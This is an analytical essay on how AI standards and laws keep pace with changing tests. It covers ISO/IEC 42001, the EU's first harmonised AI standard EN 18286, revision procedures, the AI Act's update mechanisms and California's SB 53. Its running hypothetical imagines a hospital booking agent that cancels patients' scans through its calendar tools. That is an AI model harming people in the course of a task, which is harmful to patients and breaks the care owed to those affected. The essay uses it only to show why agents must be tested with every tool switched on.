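Both firms can still conform to ISO/IEC 42001, because each has assessed its risks, documented a testing plan and followed it. A well-informed auditor might object that the first firm should have covered the tools in its risk assessment and testing plan. An auditor who doesn't know how agents work might not ask about them, and the certificate looks the same in either case.

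Other kinds of requirement might not distinguish the firms before the sale. An outcome requirement would forbid both agents from cancelling scans, but without a suitable test the hospital would learn of a breach only after an agent had cancelled one. A test requirement written for chatbots might prescribe a test of written questions, which both agents could pass. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes agent evaluations from the scope of its July document, though it says many of the document's practices apply to them and refers readers to other guides. The first firm could therefore follow that document carefully and never switch the tools on. BSI's performance test might not distinguish the firms either, because the measures Biometric Update lists all concern the text an application produces.

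A more specific process requirement would separate them: "Test the agent with every tool it will have in use." This sets a condition for testing but no questions or pass mark, so it would remain sensible after any particular set of questions had leaked. Bisconti and Galisai suggest a useful addition, a public statement of which functions the evaluation covered, which interactions remain untested, and when those will be tested. The first firm would then have to write "calendar changes: not tested" in a document that the hospital reads before it signs. The choice between process and test is therefore too coarse, because some facts about how to test last for years and a standard can safely fix them.

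### Whether process certificates predict safer systems

The two firms show that a certificate can miss a dangerous difference, but they don't show how often this happens. Certified firms might still have safer products on average. One reason to doubt this comes from a practitioner writing for Corporate Compliance Insights, who says organisations can become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. This is one person's experience rather than a measurement.

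There is also reason to expect some benefit from a process standard. In BSI's own research, cited by Biometric Update, only a quarter of business leaders had a formal AI governance programme, and 28% knew what data sources were used to train or deploy their AI models. A company that doesn't know its data sources can't properly check whether test answers leaked into the training data. A process standard would require it to start recording them. BSI does, however, earn money from certifying companies that keep such records.

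The other figure that accompanied BSI's launch came from a survey by the research firm FocalData, in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. That gives sellers a reason to buy a certificate, but it is not evidence that certified products cause fewer accidents. A 2026 NIST report on how to measure the impact of AI standards lists agreement on basic concepts and terms as one of their aims. A standard could achieve that without making any product safer.

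To find out whether the certificates predict safety, researchers would have to compare incidents at certified and uncertified firms with similar products, which would be difficult. Careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, so they might have fewer incidents even if certification changed nothing. Certified firms may also record more of their incidents, because the standard requires it, and could then look more dangerous than firms that record none. ISO/IEC 42001 dates only from 2023, so there are few years of data. BSI's launch figures don't include such a comparison, so they give the hospital no reason to expect fewer wrong bookings from a certified firm's product.

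### Layered standards

A *layered standard* puts requirements that should last in a core text and those that change quickly in separate documents. Bisconti and Galisai recommend this design for European AI standards, with a general core and a profile for each sector. The core would set out risk management, record-keeping and families of tests. It could not set sensible pass marks, because an error rate acceptable in content moderation might be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A clinical profile would therefore take a robustness test from the core and add the minimum accuracy for a particular medical use. A rail profile could use the same test with different limits, so laboratories could reuse their equipment and skills.

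NIST's 2025 outline for a standard on AI testing puts a general framework in the body and specific methods in an appendix, because some of those methods are still immature. NIST still lists the text as an outline on its project page. ISO and IEC are drafting guidance for people who design assessment schemes, the sets of rules that determine what an assessor examines and how. The public enquiry on that draft ran until 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

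Cryptography already has a layered standard, FIPS 140, which the US government sets for hardware and software that encrypt data. Its second version lists the approved algorithms in annexes, and for the third version NIST moved the list into a separate series of documents. NIST can therefore withdraw a weak algorithm without rewriting the whole standard. This shows that a layered standard can work in practice, but not how quickly NIST updates the lists.

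For the booking agent, the core could require tests with all tools turned on, repeated runs and a list of untested functions. An annex could set the number of runs and explain how to read an agent's log. The assessor would keep the letters private and replace them regularly. If the better method of reading logs appeared halfway through the contract, the standards body would need to change only the annex.

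A layered standard has drawbacks. If the annex is optional, the first firm can ignore it and still conform. If it is compulsory, assessors must learn something new and companies must pay for another round of tests each time it changes. The design also saves time only if changes to the annex can be approved faster than changes to the core. If the same committee had to put both through the same votes, the hospital would wait just as long for the new method.

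## How standards bodies revise their texts

The publisher's rules determine whether an annex can change faster than the core of a standard. ISO and IEC share a rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, which sets out who must approve what. The European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have similar rules. Under both sets of rules, national standards bodies vote on the text, and the drafters must address the comments submitted before each vote.

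### From proposal to publication

If one country's standards body wanted the international standard for booking agents to require assessors to read the agent's full log, it would submit a proposal. Members of the responsible committee usually have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must promise to send experts.

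These experts form a working group and write the *working draft*. They pass it to the whole committee as a *committee draft*, and the national bodies comment on it for two to four months. The group answers the comments and may have to circulate another version if the national bodies still disagree.

In the next stage, the *enquiry*, all national bodies receive the draft and have 12 weeks to vote, and many invite public comments at home. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the working group then makes technical changes, an eight-week *formal vote* follows, in which countries can accept or reject the text but no longer negotiate over it. A draft that needs no technical changes can go straight to publication.

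ISO's enquiry and formal vote together take 20 weeks. ISO expects an approved project to take 18, 24 or 36 months, so the two votes take up about a quarter of the shortest schedule and an eighth of the longest. Most of the time is spent writing the text and resolving comments, so shorter voting periods would save little time.

ISO asks its members at least every five years whether to confirm, revise or withdraw each published standard. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in 2023, so its first regular review is due by 2028. A committee can start a revision sooner, even the month after publication, if enough members want one.

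The committee can make a small change by issuing an *amendment*, which alters part of the text and leaves the rest in force. Amendments still go through an enquiry, and ISO's rules generally allow only two amendments or corrections before the committee has to publish a new edition. If a layered standard kept its method of reading logs in an annex, two improvements to the method would reach that limit. A committee can avoid the limit by putting the method in a separate document, as NIST did with its lists of approved encryption algorithms. But a separate international standard would need the same votes, so the committee saves time only if it also chooses a quicker type of document.

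### Quicker documents

ISO, IEC and the European bodies all publish texts that need less agreement than a full standard.

| Document | Who approves it | Public enquiry | Time until review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full standard | National standards bodies | Yes | Five years at most |
| Technical specification | National standards bodies | No | Three years |
| Workshop agreement | The people and organisations in the workshop | Optional | Three years |

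A *technical specification* suits a subject where methods are still changing or countries can't yet agree. A *workshop agreement* needs no national votes. A few hospitals, software companies and evaluators could register for a workshop, agree on a way to read agents' logs and publish it in about a year. A hospital could then write the agreement into its next contract, because buyers and sellers may cite any document they like.

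A workshop agreement would give a seller no legal protection, because it doesn't give the presumption of conformity under EU law. A workshop also represents only the people who joined it, so a seller that stayed away could fairly say that its competitors had written the test.

### The European route

After the European Commission requests a harmonised standard, and before it decides whether to cite the text, CEN and CENELEC hold a 12-week enquiry and an eight-week formal vote, in which larger countries' votes count for more. Every national member must then publish the standard as its own and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. BSI published its British edition of EN 18286 through this process.

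Seven European Commission officials follow the work of JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI, as observers without a vote. In February 2026 the Commission described the limits of their role to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. The officials explain the AI Act to the committee's experts and warn them about drafts the Commission would have to reject. The Commission checks that the text complies with the law but has no other power over the technical content.

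This check has mattered more since 2016, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over building stone in Ireland, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission then rewrote its template for standardisation requests and gave its officials guidance on when they may cite a standard. It assesses drafts against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product rather than its maker's competence or resources.

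These criteria fit a lift better than an AI agent. An agent's results vary from run to run, so a reproducible test has to specify the number of runs and the range of acceptable results. The criterion about makers fits even less well, and nobody could apply it literally to EN 18286, because a quality management standard consists mostly of duties on the maker and the AI Act itself requires a quality management system.

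The European Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after it has been cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An objection can therefore remove a bad standard from the law, but CEN and CENELEC have to write any improved version.

### The first AI standard

The Commission made its request on 22 May 2023, according to the letter in which the European Ombudswoman opened her inquiry into the process (Anjinho, 2025). The deadlines come from *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat to national officials. The last date in the table comes from *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the engineering news site Ingenieros.es.

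| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, with a deadline of April 2025. |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act. |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts. |
| April 2025 | The deadline passes without the standards. |
| Second quarter of 2025 | A new request replaces the old one and moves the deadline to August 2026. |
| 14–16 October 2025 | The boards of CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures, with a target of late 2026. |
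| 23 July 2026 | BSI announces the British edition of EN 18286. |
| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces the citation of EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal. |

The whole process took 1,246 days, or almost 41 months. The British edition appeared after about 38 months, and citation took roughly three more. The original schedule allowed 23 months for drafting and adoption.

Part of the delay arose because the Commission sent its request before the AI Act was law, so for 14 months the experts were drafting in support of a bill that could still change. Once the Act was published, they had nine months until the first deadline. The secretariat also told the national officials that the subject was complex and new, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

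In February 2025 about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards related to one another, and their structure and scope. These problems take longer to fix than unclear wording, and a committee can hardly settle what each standard should cover in two months, so the April deadline was probably already impossible to meet. The Commission seems to have expected this, since its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) gave notice of a new request on 14 January, three months before the old deadline.

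The second deadline for the standards, August 2026, was also when the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Even if every standard had arrived on time, the Commission would still have had to assess and cite it, and companies would have had to change their products, after the rules took effect. The EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists the missing standards among the reasons the old date was unrealistic.

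CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures of October 2025. A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go to public enquiry, but if the enquiry vote was positive, the standard would be published without a formal vote. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately. The boards aimed to have the standards available in the last quarter of 2026, which was still after the August deadline.

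EN 18286 was nevertheless quick for a European standard. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission puts the average development time at six years. If the Commission counts from a similar starting point, the AI standard took a little over half that long. The problem was partly that the AI Act's timetable assumed a speed that the European system rarely reaches.

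### Which standards are still missing

EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), and it covers Article 17, on quality management. By the Commission's own list, the request covers eight articles: 10 to 15, 17 and 43. JTC 21 planned four other foundational standards, and none of them appears to have a citation as of early December 2026:

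- the AI trustworthiness framework
- AI risk management
- cybersecurity
- the conformity assessment framework

JTC 21 also planned supplementary standards on datasets, bias and computer vision. Some of this work may be close to publication, since the boards' target runs until the end of December. But a published standard gives companies no presumption of conformity until it is cited, and EN 18286 was cited about three months after its British edition came out.

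The first standard covers processes, so it will probably need revising least often. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, still has no cited standard, although assessors need current tests for it more than for any other article.

The time between enquiry and citation matters for such tests because, under the October measures, the text hardly changes after the enquiry begins. CEN and CENELEC were about to open the enquiry on EN 18286 in late 2025, roughly a year before its citation. If a draft on accuracy took the same time and named a test that stayed informative for 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, the test would have about two useful months left when the standard gained legal effect. If the experts had chosen the test a few months before the enquiry, it would no longer be informative by then.

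If no adequate standard exists, the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt its own technical requirements, called *common specifications*. A company that follows them gains the same presumption of conformity as it would from a harmonised standard. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to issue any and was instead considering guidance to fill the gap. It said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not meet the Act's requirements. Common specifications would avoid the national votes, but the Commission would have to find the technical expertise it now gets from the committee and keep the text up to date.

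### The dispute over the shortcuts

CEN and CENELEC justify the measures by citing the urgent demand for AI standards. Without a standard, a company with a legal duty must work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and its lawyers, its assessor and the authorities may each reach a different answer. The secretariat had attributed delays partly to the number of experts who were new to the work, and the drafting group also addresses that problem.

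Critics say that limiting the group to experts who are already active weakens consensus, because it favours organisations that can afford to send people to meetings for years. A Commission evaluation of the European system found that the length of the process and the cost of taking part for so long were among the main difficulties for groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. This evidence only partly supports the critics, because a process that takes another two years also drives out groups with small budgets.

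How comments are handled seems to matter more than the size of the group. The enquiry is outsiders' main chance to read a draft and ask for changes. Normally the working group considers their comments before the formal vote, and a country that thinks the group has ignored a good objection can vote against the text. Under the October measures, if a hospital association found a dangerous gap in a draft, the standard would be published with the gap unless enough countries had already voted no. The association's comment would then have to wait for the next version, which needs its own enquiry and citation.

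The harm from leaving comments for the next version depends on what they raise and how soon that version follows. A request for a clearer definition can wait a year, but an objection that the prescribed test doesn't detect cancelled scans shouldn't, because by then companies will have built their testing around the first edition and may resist a change. CEN and CENELEC have promised to begin the next version immediately but have given no date for finishing it. The measures bring the first edition out sooner, but without that date, its known faults may take longer to fix.

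### The Ombudswoman's request

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the drafting group is balanced, because the public cannot see who sits on JTC 21. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs or pays them. Its code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes.

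Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained about this secrecy on 16 July 2025. The group claimed that a few large companies dominated the work, and it asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committees' minutes and working documents. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry on 26 September, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025).

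The two sides gave very different accounts of who takes part. The European Commission (2025) had already told the campaigners that experts on fundamental rights were far more involved than in other product safety work. It later cited a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, also leads the working group for the quality management, risk management and conformity assessment standards. This is some evidence against domination by large companies. But the survey results are on the closed platform, and an independent consultant may have a large technology company as a client. A few companies could also have done most of the drafting even if more than half of the experts belonged to these categories.

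The Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups because those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. This is a good reason to let the companies take part, but it doesn't explain why their names should be secret. The Commission's only answer on publishing names and documents was that somebody would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their national members.

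The legal argument depends on when a standard becomes law. In March 2024, in a case brought by the group Public.Resource.Org, the Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, and that the ruling therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not ruled on such documents. She asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness from the standards bodies.

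On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency from the organisations that develop the AI standards, according to her announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request doesn't bind the Commission. It also isn't a ruling on the October measures, since the complaint came three months before them and concerned openness rather than speed. Because the request came 39 days after the announcement of the first citation, any new openness will help only with the remaining drafts and with revisions.

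Secrecy also makes revisions harder to prepare for. A hospital negotiating a four-year contract would like to know whether a new edition will require full logs. For now, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists work in progress, but the drafts stay confidential until the enquiry. If the enquiry text is then published almost unchanged, assessors have only a few months to learn it before it takes effect.

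### Cement and radio equipment

Other European standards have been delayed too, though at different stages. The main cement standard, EN 197-1, dates from 2011. In 2021 CEN published a companion, EN 197-5, for cements with less clinker, the ingredient that causes most of cement's carbon dioxide emissions. The delay came after drafting, because the Commission did not cite the new standard. Producers therefore could not use it to give these cements the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU rules, and needed a separate technical assessment instead.

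Radio equipment is closer to the AI case because legislators also set the deadline before anyone knew when the standards would be ready. The EU's cybersecurity rules for internet-connected devices, such as smart speakers and baby monitors, were due to apply in August 2024. The Commission requested standards in August 2022, but they were late, and it postponed the rules by a year. CEN and CENELEC published the EN 18031 series in August 2024, and the Commission cited it in January 2025, about 30 months after the request.

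The Commission was dissatisfied with parts of EN 18031, so it restricted its citation of the standard. For example, a manufacturer that lets users operate a device without a password can't rely on the standard to show that the device meets the law. The rest of the standard took effect without a new edition. The Commission could treat a weak clause in an AI standard the same way, which would reduce the risk of publishing drafts before comments on them are settled. But a restriction only removes the clause's legal effect, and companies still have to find another way to meet the duty it covered.

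Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) describes a new regulation on standards that the Commission proposed on 6 October 2026. The regulation would reduce the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four. It would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim texts to support their claims of conformity, admit other standards organisations where the need is urgent or highly specialised, and add transparency duties for the standards bodies. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree to it.

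A four-year average may be adequate for cement, but it is more than three times the useful life of FrontierMath Tier 4. For AI tests, the most helpful part of the proposal may therefore be its interim texts, which would let assessors apply a test while it was still informative. However, companies would have to follow a text that the committee might still change.

### Drafts written outside the committees

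In 2025, NIST began a pilot of "zero drafts", which are meant to save time at the start of the process by giving a committee a full text to work from. Anyone may send NIST suggestions for a draft. The committee can rewrite or reject the text, and the standard must still go through the enquiry and votes.

The pilot could help most with the problem JTC 21 had in February 2025, when it still had to settle the structure and scope of its standards. People can comment on a zero draft without joining a committee or paying for travel, so the pilot may also reach groups that a working group does not. But it has been slow so far. NIST released the outline of its draft on AI testing in July 2025, and the draft was still an outline in late 2026. Once the draft is finished, even a quick committee would need 18 months or more to turn it into an international standard.

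Developers can act sooner because they don't need anyone else's vote. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes reports on how its members test and secure their most advanced models. The members have seen the newest models and failures, and they can change a recommendation as soon as they agree on a better one.

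On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. They also agreed to meet regularly about standards. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Companies could also choose how far to follow any standard that came from the meetings, unless a contract or law adopted it.

The routes differ in who can start a revision and who can prevent one:

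| Route | Who can start a revision | Who can block it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | A national body, the committee, or the five-year review | More than a quarter of all votes at the enquiry, or more than a third of the committee members voting | 18 to 36 months planned |
| Harmonised European standard | The Commission by request, or CEN and CENELEC | National bodies by vote, or the Commission by refusing citation | 41 months for EN 18286; six years on average |
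| NIST zero draft | NIST, with suggestions from the public | NIST, then the members of the standards body that receives it | More than a year for the testing outline alone, plus the normal process |
| Developers' own standard | The member companies | Any company that declines to follow it | No fixed time; possibly weeks |

Nobody outside the companies has a vote on the last route. A hospital can't object if the companies drop a test that their models fail. They can weaken a standard as quickly as they improve it. The companies may also disagree with each other, because a test that suits one company's model can make another's look bad. In a national vote, by contrast, a developer can lose even if it supplied many of the experts who wrote the draft.

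A standards body can adopt an outside text as a formal standard without drafting it again from scratch. The joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, which includes the AI committee SC 42, lets recognised organisations submit finished specifications directly to a vote by national standards bodies. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021, after developers had written and used it for years. The Commission's proposal would similarly allow wider use of outside specifications in Europe under defined conditions.

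This route could suit the log-reading method. Evaluators could try it on real agents, change it every few months as they learned what it missed, and submit it for a vote once it was stable. Hospitals could cite the early versions in their contracts. Countries that had taken no part in the work could vote to reject a text that served the people who wrote it better than its users. After adoption, though, the formal standard could fall behind the evaluators' working version if they improved the method before the standard's next revision.

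## How laws point to standards that will change

When evaluators improve a test, a hospital can rewrite a contract that relies on it, but a law that relies on the same test may stay unchanged until a parliament or agency acts. Whether the law keeps up depends largely on how it cites the standard. A *dated reference* refers to one edition, even after newer ones are published, while an *undated reference* refers to whichever edition is current.

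If a law, like the hospital's contract, names the 2026 edition of the booking standard, companies can keep counting bookings after the 2029 edition appears. If the law leaves out the year, full log review becomes compulsory when the new edition appears, even though no legislator has looked at that edition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation by Reference* is a typical dated clause. It applies outside rules "as of the date specified" and excludes later amendments or editions.

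Some laws don't name a standard. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must give the system's maker the information and access it needs, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Legislators never have to update that phrase, but the supplier and the authorities must work out what it means at the time, and they may disagree.

### When a cited standard gets a new edition

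The AI Act combines the two kinds of reference. The Act does not name editions of standards, so legislators do not need to amend it when a new edition comes out. But the presumption of conformity depends on the Commission's citations in the Official Journal, which name specific editions, such as EN 18286:2026, so the Commission has to update its list.

If CEN and CENELEC published a new edition of EN 18286 in 2029, its publication alone would not change anyone's legal position. The presumption would attach to the new edition only once the Commission had assessed and cited it. Until then, a company that followed the 2026 edition would keep the presumption. A company that moved to the new edition early would not break the law, because the standard is voluntary, but it would need other evidence that it met the Act wherever the editions differed. When the Commission cites the new edition, it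 can keep the old one on the list for a transition period.

This step can take longer than an AI test stays useful. Intertek's *EU updates harmonised standards general product safety regulation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission replaced the 2008 edition of EN 915, a standard for gymnasts' asymmetric bars, with the 2024 edition. By then the newer edition had gone more than 15 months without legal effect. The delay probably did little harm because gymnastic bars change slowly, but the AI test FrontierMath Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in 14 months.

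In the United States, a federal agency can make a private standard binding by *incorporation by reference*, which means citing it in a regulation with the approval of the Director of the Federal Register. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) limits each approval to one edition and excludes future revisions. The agency must give the standard's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation* (2026) shows that precise wording was still required in August 2026. An agency therefore can't use this procedure to make an undated reference.

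To adopt a new edition, the agency has to change its regulation:

1. It proposes the change, summarises the new edition and explains how the people affected can obtain it. It normally also takes public comments.
2. It asks the Director for approval at least 20 working days before it submits the final rule, and files a copy of the standard.
3. It publishes a notice and amends the Code of Federal Regulations.

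The Director has 20 working days to decide once the agency has met the requirements, so most of the delay is likely to come from the agency's own work. The rules set no deadline for the agency to start. In 1979 the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* introduced procedures that agencies had to follow to keep their approvals, partly so that the cited material would stay up to date, but the 2018 text has no renewal procedure. Circular A-119, a White House Office of Management and Budget policy, directs agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to government-written ones, which adds to the number of outside texts they have to watch.

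An outdated citation can cause more trouble in the American system than in the European one. A European company that follows a newer edition gives up a convenient way to prove that it complies, but an American company that does the same may break the law, because the edition cited in the regulation is mandatory. If the 2029 edition dropped the 500-letter test and the regulation still cited the 2026 edition, the American company would have to run both tests or persuade the agency to change the rule.

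### Other ways to update a law

Legislators can also let someone else change the detailed rules, or set a time for looking at them again. The AI Act does this in several ways:

| Device | Provision | Who acts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common specifications | Article 41 | The Commission, by implementing act | A committee of member states votes |
| Delegated acts | Article 97, with a specific power such as Article 51(3) | The Commission | The Parliament or the Council can object |
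| Codes of practice | Article 56 | The AI Office helps companies and others write them, and the Commission assesses them | Companies can decline to sign |
| Review clause | Article 112 | The Commission reviews and reports | Some changes need a new law |
| Expiry date | Article 97(2) | The Parliament or the Council can refuse renewal | The power renews itself if neither objects |

*Common specifications* are technical requirements that the Commission can write when standards are missing. It must first have asked the standards bodies for a standard, and they must have refused, missed the deadline, or produced a text that neglects fundamental rights or departs from the request. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 41* also requires that the Commission has cited no standard on the subject and expects to cite none "within a reasonable period", which the article does not define. While CEN and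 CENELEC keep promising drafts within months, the Commission would struggle to argue that none is coming. A recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces adds that the Commission should consider a standard's technical complexity before it turns to common specifications because of a delay, and AI standards are nearly always complex.

A company that departs from common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Member states can report faults in the specifications, and the Commission can then amend them. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications. Companies might therefore have to adapt twice in a short time, first to the specifications and then to the standard. The EU nevertheless seems to find common specifications useful, since the Council sent the Parliament a text in 2026 that deals with them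 in six other product laws, including those on batteries and machinery (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

A *delegated act* lets the Commission change a specified part of the law itself. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission change that threshold by delegated act. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the Commission could lower the threshold. The Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, or six if either extended the period.

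The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave the Commission a similar power over the list of AI system types that assessors apply to examine. AI agents currently share a category with other "emerging AI technologies", but the Commission can now give them their own category without asking legislators to amend the Act.

The Commission cannot use a delegated act to change the list of banned AI practices. Article 112 requires it to consider every year whether the list needs to change, but only legislators can change it, and they do not have to agree with the Commission's findings. When AI tools that produce sexual images of real people without consent became widespread, the Parliament and the Council had to pass the ban themselves in the 2026 amendment. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

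The expiry date on the Commission's powers is weak. Most of the powers began on 1 August 2024 and last five years, then renew for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. A stricter expiry clause would end each power, or each threshold, unless someone voted to keep it. That would force a decision, but a busy parliament could let a useful rule lapse by accident.

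The 2026 amendment also lets companies use compliance with one law to show compliance with another. AI systems that meet the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting those of the AI Act, to the extent that their declaration of conformity covers those requirements. This partly makes up for the lack of an AI cybersecurity standard. Similarly, until the EU has cited standards for AI in machinery, a machine maker can use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity under the machinery law. A delay or fault in one law's standards therefore also affects companies under the other.

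### The EU code of practice

The general-purpose AI code of practice covers models that can do many kinds of task, such as OpenAI's GPT models. The Commission has not yet asked for any harmonised standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Article 41 requires such a request before the Commission can write common specifications, so it can't write those yet. Developers of these models can show that they meet the Act by following the code or in some other way.

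In the code's *Safety and Security Chapter*, developers of models with systemic risk commit to creating, using and updating a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing that risk. Under Measure 1.3, they reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. The framework can therefore change every few months while the code stays the same.

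METR's time-horizon tests show how this might work. In early 2026, a developer could reasonably have used them to measure how long a task its model could complete. In May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. After that, a developer with a very capable model could hardly call the tests state of the art on their own, so its duty would change without an amendment to the code.

The phrase works only if somebody is willing to say when a method is out of date. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the Act. The code also discourages narrow readings. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes a passage in which signatories accept "purposive interpretation" because AI develops so quickly. A developer that ran an outdated test could not easily defend itself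 by showing that the test met the literal wording. But a developer acting in good faith may not know how much testing the AI Office expects until the Office examines its work.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, with a note that readers should not expect them in the final version. It also included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on how to review and adapt the code.

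The code still needs formal updates because some faults lie in the measures themselves. In its Q&A on the code, the European Commission said that the AI Office would review it at least every two years and might propose a streamlined procedure. *From Code to Compliance*, published by interface, listed creating ways to update the code among the AI Office's remaining tasks. The Office does not appear to have revised the code since July 2025, and a two-year cycle would not require a review before the summer of 2027.

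Meanwhile, the AI Office has been explaining the existing text. In July 2026 it met the signatories to discuss clauses that would let a developer advance its models because a competitor might deploy an unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Office wanted developers to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, gives a legal interpretation of the commitment on who manages risk inside a company and includes a detailed checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries.

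Guidance like this can appear within months and needs no new signatures. But developers signed only the code, so they could dispute any checklist item that goes beyond the code's wording. If the Office relies on guidance for too long, newcomers will have to read more and more reports to learn what a short commitment means.

The 2026 amendment made the code easier to update but did not increase its legal weight. Previously, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act. Now it assesses whether the code covers the Act's obligations, taking account of the opinion of a board of member states, and publishes the result. The European Union reasoned that a formal act was unnecessary because codes do not give a presumption of conformity. The Commission has described the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but according to the European Parliament briefing, only the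 standards offer that presumption.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refers to standards more loosely. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no standard and does not require the developer to adopt one.

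A developer could write that it reviews new standards every quarter and adopts those it finds useful. That would probably satisfy the duty to describe its approach, even if it never adopted any. But the developer must also comply with its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework promised to use the current edition of a named standard, that undated reference would turn a voluntary standard into a legal duty for the developer. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the promise vague.

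Publication is the main protection against empty promises. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and describe what would trigger an update. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Customers and researchers can then see when a developer drops a test and judge whether the explanation is convincing, but they can't force it to choose a better test.

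The California Department of Technology reviews the thresholds separately. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, it must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of academics, industry and others. It must also consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify this. A simple measure such as computing power meets these last two criteria more easily than a test of dangerous abilities, even if the test would identify risky models better.

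The Department can only recommend. If it found in December that a much smaller model had become as dangerous as the largest ones, the Legislature would have to amend the law, whereas the European Commission could change its computing threshold itself. California's review comes round every year, but a good recommendation could then wait through a legislative session or longer. (SB 813, the state's law on AI auditors, has its own review duty.)

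Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's. A developer can then comply with the federal rule instead. If the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, the Office must revoke the designation. Until it does, a developer that follows the weaker federal rule still counts as complying with the state's, so the arrangement stays current only if the Office keeps track of changes in federal law.

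### The argument over undated references

Legislators could avoid many of these steps by writing more undated references. The law would then improve whenever the standards body improved a test. They would also spare an exporter from following the 2026 edition in one country and the 2029 edition in another because the two legislatures worked at different speeds.

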